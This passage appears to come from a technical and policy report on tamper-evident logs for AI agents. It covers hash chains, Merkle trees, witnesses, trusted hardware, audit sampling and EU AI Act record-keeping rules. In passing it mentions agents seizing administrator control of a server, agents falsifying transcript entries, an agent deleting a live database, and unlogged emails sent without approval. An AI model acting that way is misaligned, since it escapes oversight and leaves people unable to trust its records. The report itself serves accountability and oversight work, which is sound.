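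tagⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, cⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

The logging machine then erases Aⱼ. A hash function works in only one direction, so an intruder who arrives after record 1,000 finds A₁₀₀₁ but cannot work back to A₆. The intruder can delete record 6 but cannot write a valid replacement. The trusted machine can compute every key from A₀ and check every tag.

When agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's servers in July 2026, a log like this would have let investigators trust that nobody had altered the entries from before the takeover. It would not have protected later entries because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, an attacker who controls a machine can make it write anything to the log.

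Unlike digital signatures, these tags use the same secret key for creation and checking, so anyone who can check them can also forge them. The customer's expert would need that key, and the developer could then accuse the expert of tampering. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that outsiders can verify a log without being able to forge one.

Neither version protects the customer from the developer, who can copy each key before the software erases it and rewrite the log later. No outsider can confirm that every copy of a key has been destroyed. Schneier and Kelsey suggest a partial solution, in which separate machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. If the developer and the hosting company did this every few minutes, the developer could not rewrite its log without also persuading the hosting company to change its own.

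### Timestamps and witnesses

A timestamp authority is an organisation that receives a hash, adds the time and signs the result, in a format defined by the internet standard RFC 3161. If an authority stamped the hash of the agent's log at 02:15, five minutes after the deletion, the developer could not produce a new version in December with a stamp from that night. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, explains that such a stamp gives only the latest time at which a record could have been created. The record could be older, and its contents could be false.

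A developer could also have two versions of the log timestamped at 02:15, one with the word "live" and one without, and decide later which to disclose. That would take foresight, but software could automatically produce a sanitised copy of every log. A timestamp authority receives only hashes, so it has no reason to notice that two of them come from logs of the same session.

A witness is an outside party that stores a log's commitments in sequence, so that the developer cannot later replace the log unnoticed. The witness should accept a new commitment only if the new log contains everything in the old one, in the same order. Otherwise the developer could submit an altered log as though it were the old log with new entries added.

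The shorter the interval between commitments, the less time the developer has to alter a record. If the witness receives one commitment at 02:00 and another at 03:00, an employee has 50 minutes to edit a record from 02:10. With a commitment every ten seconds, the employee has at most ten seconds. Companies seldom learn of an incident within an hour, so even hourly commitments would prevent most alterations made in response to a complaint.

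With a hash chain, the witness would have to process every record added since the last commitment to check that no earlier record had been changed or removed. A busy AI service produces millions of records a day, many of them private.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much smaller. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. With eight records, the tree looks like this:

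```
                      root
               /                \
          h1234                  h5678
         /     \                /     \
      h12       h34          h56       h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1    h2  h3    h4     h5    h6  h7    h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of record 6, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined, and so on. The root depends on every record, so the developer can send it to the witness as the commitment.

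The customer's expert can now check record 6 without seeing the other seven records. The developer supplies the record and three hashes (h5, h78 and h1234), which together form an inclusion proof. The expert takes four steps:

1. Hash record 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 together to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 together to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together, and compare the result with the root that the witness stored.

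If they match, the log contained exactly this text in this position when the witness received the root. If an employee had later removed "live", step 1 would give a different hash and step 4 would fail.

A consistency proof establishes that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the witness also received a root when the log had only six records. That root was H(h1234 ‖ h56). Once the log has eight, the developer sends the new root along with h1234, h56 and h78, and the witness makes two calculations:

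- H(h1234 ‖ h56) must equal the old root.
- H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)) must equal the new root.

If someone changed record 6 between the old root and the new one, h56 changed too. No value the developer sends can pass both tests, because the original h56 matches only the old root and the altered one matches only the new root.

These proofs stay small because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) shows how to use trees for growing logs run by an untrusted operator. For a log of 80 million events, their program returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

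Their program handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing. A company running a million agent sessions a day, with 50 model calls each, makes about 580 calls a second. One core from 2009 could nearly keep up with that even if each call produced several records.

Crosby and Wallach stress that the tree only makes tampering detectable. A developer that knows nobody will check a particular commitment can alter the records behind it without being caught. Somebody has to request the proofs, though checking a random sample is enough to make repeated tampering very risky.

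### How Certificate Transparency works

The largest test of these ideas has been in website security. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches for the bank's key. A careless or hacked authority could issue a certificate for the bank's address to a thief. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed, makes authorities enter certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees. *Right to History* (2026), a paper that proposes a similar log for AI agents, reports that Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

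A certificate authority submits a certificate to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually a day. Chrome and Safari reject certificates that have too few of these promises. Website owners and security companies watch the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued. In September 2015, Google found one for google.com that Symantec had issued without permission.

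Outsiders also check the logs themselves. In June 2021, one wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, made a log run by the company DigiCert inconsistent with the root it had signed. Independent monitors noticed, and DigiCert stopped adding certificates to that log.

A dishonest log operator could show the victim of a false certificate a version of the log that includes it, and show everyone else a version without it. This attack, known as a split view, would be hard to notice because both versions would have valid proofs. The designers of Certificate Transparency recognised the danger and wanted users' software to compare the roots it received, but according to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), they left the method for later. In practice, the main protection is that browsers require promises from logs with different operators, who would have to cheat together. Chrome also samples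 the promises its users receive and checks whether the logs have kept them.

Another solution is to have several witnesses sign each root, but only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Readers then accept only roots with enough signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. To show different readers conflicting versions of the log, the developer needs three signatures on each version, or six in total, so one witness that signs both is enough. If readers require four signatures, the developer needs eight, so at least three witnesses have to sign both. A rule for AI logs should therefore specify both the number of witnesses and the number of signatures required.

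An AI log would lack one of the strengths of Certificate Transparency. Anyone can read a certificate log, so anyone might spot a false certificate. Most AI transcripts are private, so although witnesses can confirm that a transcript hasn't changed, they can't notice when something in it looks wrong.

### Hiding some records without breaking the proof

A developer can redact a record by replacing it with its hash, which Crosby and Wallach call a stub. The expert can still calculate the root and can see that the developer withheld something at that position. If the software hashes each field separately, the developer can hide a customer's name and disclose the rest of the record.

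A plain hash hides short text badly. If the hidden field is a four-digit code, an outsider can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. The software should attach a long random number, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, and disclose the salt only with the field. If the company later has to erase the customer's name, it can destroy the name and its salt. The remaining hash is then practically useless to anyone trying to guess the name, and the rest of the log still passes its checks.

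*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that encrypts each event separately. It derives a key for each batch from a master key, then a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys, which can't decrypt the others. But if a court compels the company to hand over a batch key, the court can read every event in that batch. Deleting one event's key also doesn't make the event permanently unreadable, because the company can derive the same key again.

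Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds a signed statement that the software removed a secret, without revealing the secret. In tests after repairs to the redaction rules, the software removed all 14 types of planted password and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. The customer can learn from the statement who vouches for the redaction, but not whether the hidden text was a password or the word "live". A judge or neutral expert has to see the original text and its salt to settle that. The hash of the text and salt must match the one in the tree, so the developer cannot show a harmless substitute.

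### What trusted hardware can attest

None of these methods shows which program wrote the log. The developer might publish an accurate recorder but run a modified version that removes embarrassing words before hashing anything.

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where the machine's owner cannot read or change a running program. In remote attestation, the chip hashes the program's code when the program starts and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider then compares that hash with the hash of the published program. Birkholz and colleagues designed their format for agent sessions so that signed records can be part of the evidence in such a check and can also go into a public log like those for certificates.

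Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using attestation for the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls, although they have not built such a system. An outsider could then confirm that the gateway was running an unmodified recorder. Attestation would not show that the information reaching the gateway was true, or that the developer had no other agent that bypassed the gateway.

Attestation also requires outsiders to trust the chip instead of the developer, but the chip sits in the developer's own building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel servers using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. Trusted hardware therefore defends well against remote intruders but less well against the company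 that owns the machine.

### The agent-logging systems of 2026

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen widely used agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log to which that software could only add entries, and one of those also computed a checksum. The other thirteen did neither.

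*Agent Flight Recorder* is one of the more fully tested alternatives. It records each proposed action, the safety checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. The software chains the events, builds a Merkle tree for every 100, and publishes a hash of each tree's root and the previous published hash on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

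| Version of the recorder | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logging | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| With published hashes | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

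The chain did not detect an edit to the final event because no later record depended on it. A fork is a second, internally consistent version of the log that departs from the original at some point. The fork test is the closest to what a dishonest developer would do, and the recorder detected forks only when it could compare them with externally published hashes.

The full system took about 27 microseconds longer per event than plain logging, too little to notice during a tool call. Once every 100 events, it also prepared a hash for the blockchain, which took about 30 milliseconds. The researchers also replayed 38 events from real coding sessions and found a similar pattern, with smaller delays. But they wrote both the attacks and the checks, and no outside investigator has used the recorder on a real incident.

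*NovaFabric* packages a whole agent run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. Its checks rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried. It recorded every expected model call but only about 65% of the evidence streams that the test scenarios specified, because it does not yet capture some kinds of event. In a trial with 314 machines, it lost no packages, but it could accept only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% took at least about 27 seconds. Those delays matter because a record is easier to alter before the software seals it.

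*NovaFabric* is designed to drop records rather than slow down the agent. That suits a company that wants its agents to keep working. For an agent with permission to delete live databases, it would be safer to block all deletions whenever the recorder is unavailable.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the system's main weakness, which is that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. The system is meant to let outsiders verify a package with ordinary tools, but no independent verifier has tried this yet.

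In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the outside service that an agent calls, such as a payment company, holds the signing key. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a Merkle log that independent witnesses sign. If a travel agency's agent refunded €840, the agency would have a receipt that neither its own staff nor the model's developer could forge.

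The scheme also detects receipts backdated with a stolen key. If a thief takes the payment company's key in November and signs a receipt dated October, the log's record of when the receipt arrived shows that the date is false. But the service could help the agent's operator cheat, and an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. Figuera concedes that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts. A harmed customer who does not own the agent would also need the owner's help to read a receipt.

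### Does a public blockchain add anything?

A public blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Once it accepts a hash, anyone can look up the hash and no single company can remove it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that this lets strangers settle a dispute without having agreed beforehand on a witness to trust. They discuss how the blockchain compares with timestamp authorities and public logs, but their experiments did not include either. The forks failed because an outside copy of the hashes existed, and any honest witness could have supplied one.

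An investigator still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the developer's recorder, and the developer has to announce that separately in advance. The developer could publish hashes for a second log from an account it had told nobody about. Because the blockchain stores only hashes, the developer can still lose or withhold the transcript.

Cost is no longer a strong objection to publishing hashes on a blockchain. The researchers estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, with one hash for every 100 events. The price depends on the number of hashes, so at the same rates, publishing one a minute for a year would cost about $1,200 on the cheaper network, however many events the agents generated. But many such networks rely on a single operator to order transactions, which makes them less independent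 than they may seem.

Brömme proposes a blockchain-based recorder but writes that timestamps or public logs could serve the same purpose under different assumptions about whom to trust. A blockchain would add little for a developer whose regulator can name four or five witnesses in advance. It makes more sense when companies in different countries cannot agree on a witness, or as an extra witness alongside others.

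### What a valid proof leaves open

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made the software falsify what it recorded. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them. A hash chain would also have preserved the entries that agents falsified in the Hugging Face transcripts.

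Records can also be incomplete by accident. The same researchers ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the software rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record outside the agent's software.

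*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that stronger cryptography cannot reveal actions left out of a log. For example, a company might require human approval for every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent could send three approved emails and log them all, or it could also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log, its signatures and the commitments held by witnesses would be identical in both cases, so no check that uses only these can distinguish them.

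Certificate Transparency partly avoids this problem because browsers reject a certificate that its authority has not submitted to the logs. A database server, however, will delete data whether or not anyone has logged the deletion. If the developer's recorder drops the word "live" before it computes the first hash, every proof will still succeed, and the witnesses will store the hash of a log that lacks the word.

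## Which designs stop a developer from disclosing only what suits it?

The hosting company could set its database server to refuse any deletion that arrives without a log number. The agent's software would first send the planned deletion to a recorder, which would store it and return a number for the server to check before deleting anything. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) cites prototypes that work this way, as well as several published designs that let an agent carry on when logging fails. The safer design can still leave a false entry if the server crashes after the recorder has stored the request but before deleting the data, so the server also needs to report what it did.

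A checkpoint controls only the actions that pass through it. The developer could still leave out what the model read, lose the transcript, hand over only the favourable parts or explain them misleadingly.

### Numbers and counts

Suppose the recorder numbers the agent's events that night from 1 to 60. A missing number would reveal a deletion, but a developer that controls the numbering can remove event 31 and renumber the rest. To prevent this, the recorder should regularly send a witness the number of sessions and events so far, along with the commitment to their contents. A witness that received a count of 60 at 02:15 will notice if the log later has only 59.

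The recorder should send a count even when nothing has happened. Otherwise an hour with no events looks the same as an hour when someone switched the recorder off.

*Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a format that numbers each agent's records from zero and treats an unbroken sequence as showing that nothing was omitted. This claim is too strong, because an action that is never recorded leaves no gap in the sequence, even when an outside custodian assigns the numbers, as the format allows.

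Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used simulations to test how well gaps in a log's numbering reveal the true number of actions. Each test produced a range that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. The range did so 94% of the time when records vanished one by one at random, 0.2% when one action in twenty bypassed the numbering, and 0% when records vanished in blocks of twelve. The method has to guess how many records vanished after the last surviving number. A witness that holds the final count makes that guess unnecessary, but it can't count the actions that bypassed the numbering.

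### Records that the developer does not hold

Counterpart records are the records that cloud hosts, deployers and tool providers keep of the same events. An investigator should compare them with the developer's log and look for entries missing from either. An entry missing from the developer's log suggests that the developer left it out. If an entry appears only in the developer's log, the developer may have invented it, or the action may never have reached its target.

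Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison with a recorder outside the agent's software, which logged the traffic to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Using rules they had fixed beforehand, they detected 64 of 66 planted alterations across 84 runs, with no false alarms. Because they controlled the recorder too, they also obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, which matched theirs exactly. A provider's copies are a good check on a deployer but not on a developer that is itself the provider, so the deployer's copies matter more in that case.

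Traffic records can also contain false results. In another experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the traffic record. The separate record of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs in which a test failed, because it included the test program's exit code.

A mismatch doesn't always identify who acted. If a mail gateway reveals a fourth email that is missing from the agent's log, as in Zhao's example, a person using the same account may have sent it. Tool providers should therefore record which program made each call as well as which account it used.

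The value of a signed receipt depends on who holds the key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, using a key that the model cannot reach. This exposes a model that invents a call, but the company running the software could sign a false receipt. In Figuera's scheme, the service that receives the call signs the receipt instead. Each receipt took about half a millisecond to create and was under half a kilobyte, so processing time and storage are not the main obstacles. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the scheme in 2026.

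The operator of a public log can also leave receipts out of search results. If the log contains twenty receipts for an agent, the operator could return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the operator signs a statement that the list is complete, the agent's owner downloads the whole log, or services publish each receipt in several logs.

### Estimating what is missing

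Suppose a tool provider has records of 200 calls from the agent, and the investigator finds 190 of them in the developer's log. The log's observed coverage is 95%, assuming that both sets of records cover the same agent and period and that the investigator matched the calls correctly. A shared identifier is the preferred way to match them.

The figure describes only those 200 calls. It applies to the agent's other tools only if the developer logged those equally well. If the 200 were a random sample of all the agent's calls, the true coverage would probably be between 91% and 97%. The percentage also gives every call equal weight, although the ten missing calls could all be deletions.

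Some calls may be missing from both sets of records. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations with a method called capture-recapture, which can help here too. If the developer's log has 209 calls to this provider, including the 190 that match, then:

estimated total = (200 × 209) / 190 = 220

Together the two sets contain 219 different calls, so the estimated number missing from both is one. This assumes that every entry describes a real call, and that calls missing from one set are no more likely than other calls to be missing from the second. The estimate would be too low if a network fault erased the same calls from both sets, or if the developer sent its most sensitive calls through another provider.

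Theodoro tried a version of this method on a system that lost records because the programs forwarding them kept shutting down. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs with data problems, the 95% range contained the true count in 269 of the remaining 277. That result depended on a separate record of the system's final state, without which the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs.

Other tests, with simulated losses, show that the method can easily fail. When Theodoro matched records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier, the range was right 89% of the time in one environment and 40% in another. When losses were a fifth higher among actions that one of the records could not capture, the range was right 19% of the time. Nothing in the results indicated when the range was wrong. No developer in these simulations was choosing which records to hide, so an investigator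 should be even more cautious about an estimate when the developer is hostile.

### Why 299 random draws?

An investigator can also ask for records at random. This requires an independent index, meaning a list of the records that should exist, made by someone other than the developer. The hosting company's list of its own session identifiers would do. If 1% of the sessions on the list are missing from the developer's log, each random draw has a 99% chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that n draws all do so is:

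0.99ⁿ

If 1% of a log's entries are missing, an investigator who checks 299 entries at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The number of draws needed for that chance is roughly three divided by the missing share, so detecting a loss of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The size of the log hardly affects this number. The 100 messages that the Hugging Face researchers drew would have had a 63% chance of exposing a 1% loss.

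The developer has to commit to its log before it learns which sessions the investigator has drawn. Otherwise, it could repair or invent just those sessions. If the developer can't produce a session by the deadline, the investigator should count that session as missing.

Random draws can detect widespread omissions but are unlikely to find a single one. If the developer removed only the session in which the agent deleted the database, 299 draws from a million sessions would have a 0.03% chance of including it. The investigator should request that session directly, using the hosting company's identifier.

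A search that the developer designs cannot establish whether sessions are missing from the log, however many records it finds. Even if it returns 299 intact sessions, a missing session could never have been among them. The developer may also have chosen search terms that avoid the worst sessions, so nobody can calculate the chance that a given session would have appeared.

Checking a sample of what the search rejected won't help much when relevant records are rare. In the copyright case over ChatGPT's output, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million sampled conversations. If OpenAI's search had missed all of them, reading 299 random rejects would have had less than a 2% chance of finding one.

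The publishers therefore needed the whole sample. Judge Stein upheld the order to produce it and rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome method. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) points out that when one side controls the search tool, the index and the matching rules, the other side may be unable to check that the results are complete.

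### Who should hold the copies?

A regulator or an escrow agent could hold a copy of the logs. An escrow agent is a neutral company that stores something for others and releases it under agreed conditions.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Costs least and keeps private data in one place | Can lose, delay or filter the records |
| Escrow agent | Still has a copy if the developer deletes its own or goes out of business | May favour the developer that pays it |
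| Regulator | Can use legal powers to demand missing records | Would hold vast numbers of private conversations, and might not share them with an injured customer |

Under Emirdag's specification, an independent custodian checks each record and issues a signed receipt. But the record contains hashes of the agent's input, output and reasoning, with optional summaries, rather than the full text, so the custodian could not replace a lost transcript.

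An escrow agent should receive the encrypted full text of each session soon after it ends. A court or another outside body could hold the key, so that neither the agent nor anyone who broke into its servers could read the conversations. The contract should prevent the developer from dismissing the agent or withdrawing records during a dispute. A regulator could hold every developer's regular counts and commitments, which contain no conversations, and collect full transcripts only after serious incidents.

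### Searching the records

The two sides should agree on what they are testing before anyone reads the logs. Zhao recommends that a claim about an agent specify the policy, the period, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. The hosting company might claim that in November its agents deleted only databases on an approved list. One authenticated deletion of an unlisted database would disprove this. To support the claim, an auditor would need evidence that the records include every deletion. Without that evidence the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record. The developer then can't present an incomplete log as proof that nothing went wrong.

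A developer that runs searches should disclose the exact terms, the dates, the systems it searched, the number of results, and what it excluded and why. It should also disclose what search tools it has. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search ChatGPT's logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so. They also allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI writes in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to hand over the sample.

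Redaction can make a complete set of records useless. According to the motion, OpenAI's first version of the sample had more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January 2026, the magistrate judge called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. A developer should give a reason for every redaction, and a neutral reviewer should check a random sample of the hidden passages.

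Investigators who work on a developer's premises also need control over their work, including the ability to use their own software and keep a copy of their results where the developer can't delete it. According to the motion, the publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data on the company's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They told the court that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches in progress and erased saved results.

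They should also receive the surrounding records, which for the database deletion would include the whole session, any earlier session whose memories the agent used, and a random selection of ordinary sessions with the same model version. A transcript that starts at 02:10 could omit a warning the agent received at 02:07. Records from before a system change are also useful for comparison. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more ChatGPT logs from before the company added a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

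### Reading and rerunning

Two analysts, one of them chosen by the injured party, should read the disputed records separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. This can expose a careless or biased reading, but both analysts may miss the same thing. Dai and colleagues asked people and AI models whether agent records had been altered. Some were originals, and others contained one careful change.

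| Reader | Altered records that the reader flagged | Unaltered records that the reader flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority vote | 37% | 10% |

Of the models tested, Gemini found the most alterations but also raised the most false alarms, so a second model could help investigators decide which of its warnings to pursue. But Claude and DeepSeek, the two models tested on missing replies, could not distinguish records with a missing reply from honest ones. Stronger models may notice more, but no reader can reliably detect an omission that leaves no trace in the material.

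All three models also overstated the share of their evidence that came from something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they cited did not appear in the material. An investigator should have a program check every quotation against the log and label who wrote it.

A right to rerun the system lets investigators test the developer's explanation. They should set the number of runs and the conditions in advance, and receive every result. If the agent deletes the live database in 20% of runs, a batch of five runs will contain no deletion about a third of the time. A developer that could repeat the batch and choose which one to report would soon get one with no deletions.

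The investigators also need the agent's tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed recorded sessions by feeding the model's stored responses back to the agent's software. Only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to the end, because the system did not also supply the tools' stored results. Such a replay also cannot show how the model would respond to a different instruction.

Finally, the investigators need the right to publish their disagreements with the developer and with each other. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face researchers' report. Under a fairer rule, the developer would have a short, fixed period to request the removal of passwords, personal data and specific trade secrets, and a neutral person would decide each request. The published report should mark each cut and give the reason for it. The developer could publish a reply, but could not delay the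 report or remove a conclusion because it disagreed.

The table rates how far each design limits the developer's choices about what to record, what to keep, what to hand over and how others read it.

| Design | Recording | Keeping | Handing over | Reading | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a stored record | Strongly | No | No | No | Control actions that avoid the checkpoint |
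| Continuous numbers and witnessed counts | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | No | Reveal events that never received a number, or recover lost text |
| Counterpart records and receipts signed by the receiver | Strongly | Partly | Strongly | Partly | Cover events inside the developer's own systems |
| Random draws from an independent index | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | No | Reliably find a single missing record |
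| Custody by an escrow agent or regulator | No | Strongly | Strongly | No | Supply what the developer never deposited |
| Disclosure of searches, exclusions and surrounding records | No | No | Strongly | Partly | Find records in systems that nobody searched |
| Separate analysts and more than one model | No | No | No | Strongly | Reliably notice what is missing from all their material |
| Right to rerun the system | No | Partly | No | Strongly | Prove what happened the first time |
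| Right to publish disagreement | No | No | Partly | Strongly | Supply missing evidence |

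## What do current laws require developers to keep and hand over?

A developer has little reason to adopt designs that limit its choices unless a law or an important customer requires them. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI logs, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI safety incidents, and Congress is considering bills that would override some state AI laws.

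### Logging under the AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products, such as medical devices, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The others are used for sensitive work listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure.

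Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applications and rejects the weakest. Under *Article 12*, the agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the agent may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the company monitor the agent after sale, and help the employer monitor it in use. These required purposes do not include explaining a rejection to an applicant, although the same records might help with that.

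The Act does not list the fields such a log needs, and appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider could therefore argue that a time and a final score are enough, while the applicant's lawyer would also want the text the model read.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, is the only use with a minimum list of what the log must record. The list covers the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. It doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator might not have the records to work out how often the system missed somebody.

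*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a good technical log is not enough when people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not capture. In the hiring case, the log might record that a recruiter approved a rejection but not whether she had read the application or knew that she was supposed to.

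### Six months, if the company controls the log

activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the retention rule for providers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law (particularly on data protection) provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

The six-month minimum is much longer than the 30 days that some developers keep logs today, but it may still be too short. An applicant whom the agent rejected in January 2028 might learn in September that it had rejected almost everyone over 50. If the company had kept its logs for only the minimum period, the record of her application would be gone. She could argue that six months was not a suitable period for a hiring tool, but the record would be lost even if she won.

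Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If the seller of the hiring agent built it on another company's model, the model's developer might hold reasoning that the seller never receives. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs to comply with the Act. A 2026 amendment made breaches of this article punishable by fines. But the applicant is not a party to that agreement, and the companies could write it without mentioning logs of individual decisions.

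Under *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, authorities can get access to the logs by making a reasoned request, but only if the provider controls them. The provider must also supply documents showing that the system complies with the Act, in an official EU language that the authority can easily understand. The article has no similar rule for the format of the logs, so a company might have to translate its manual but not the event codes in its logs.

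These articles do not give the rejected applicant access to the logs. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, but the employer would write that explanation itself. People who suffer physical injury or property damage, however, can ask for disclosure under the Product Liability Directive.

### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

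The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting incidents. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For example, a company that suspected its hiring agent of discrimination could not retrain the agent to test a theory before informing the authorities, because outsiders could no longer examine the version that rejected the applicant. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious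 AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance includes the same restriction.

This rule is weaker than a duty to preserve evidence. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission, so it could email them and start retraining the system minutes later. The rule covers alterations made during an investigation, but it does not clearly cover a routine update, or the scheduled deletion of a log while investigators are still reading other records. A better rule would require the provider to save a copy of the system and stop deleting its logs as soon as it learned of the incident.

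### The new dates

The logging duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

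The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, because the delay does not cover that article. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems, so the duty probably doesn't bind anyone yet.

Older systems may be exempt from the logging rules for longer. A provider that lawfully sold even one copy of its hiring agent before the new date can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It should, because a new model can reject different applicants even if the rest of the software stays the same.

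The amendment also lets the Commission limit certain duties for regulated products, including the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 21, if other EU laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

### What falls outside the logging duties

The agent that deleted the order database would probably not be high-risk, despite the damage it caused. Annex III covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but under the amendment, software used only for efficiency or automation counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Annex III doesn't cover the travel agency's refund agent either. Many business agents that spend money or delete files will have no logging duty under the Act.

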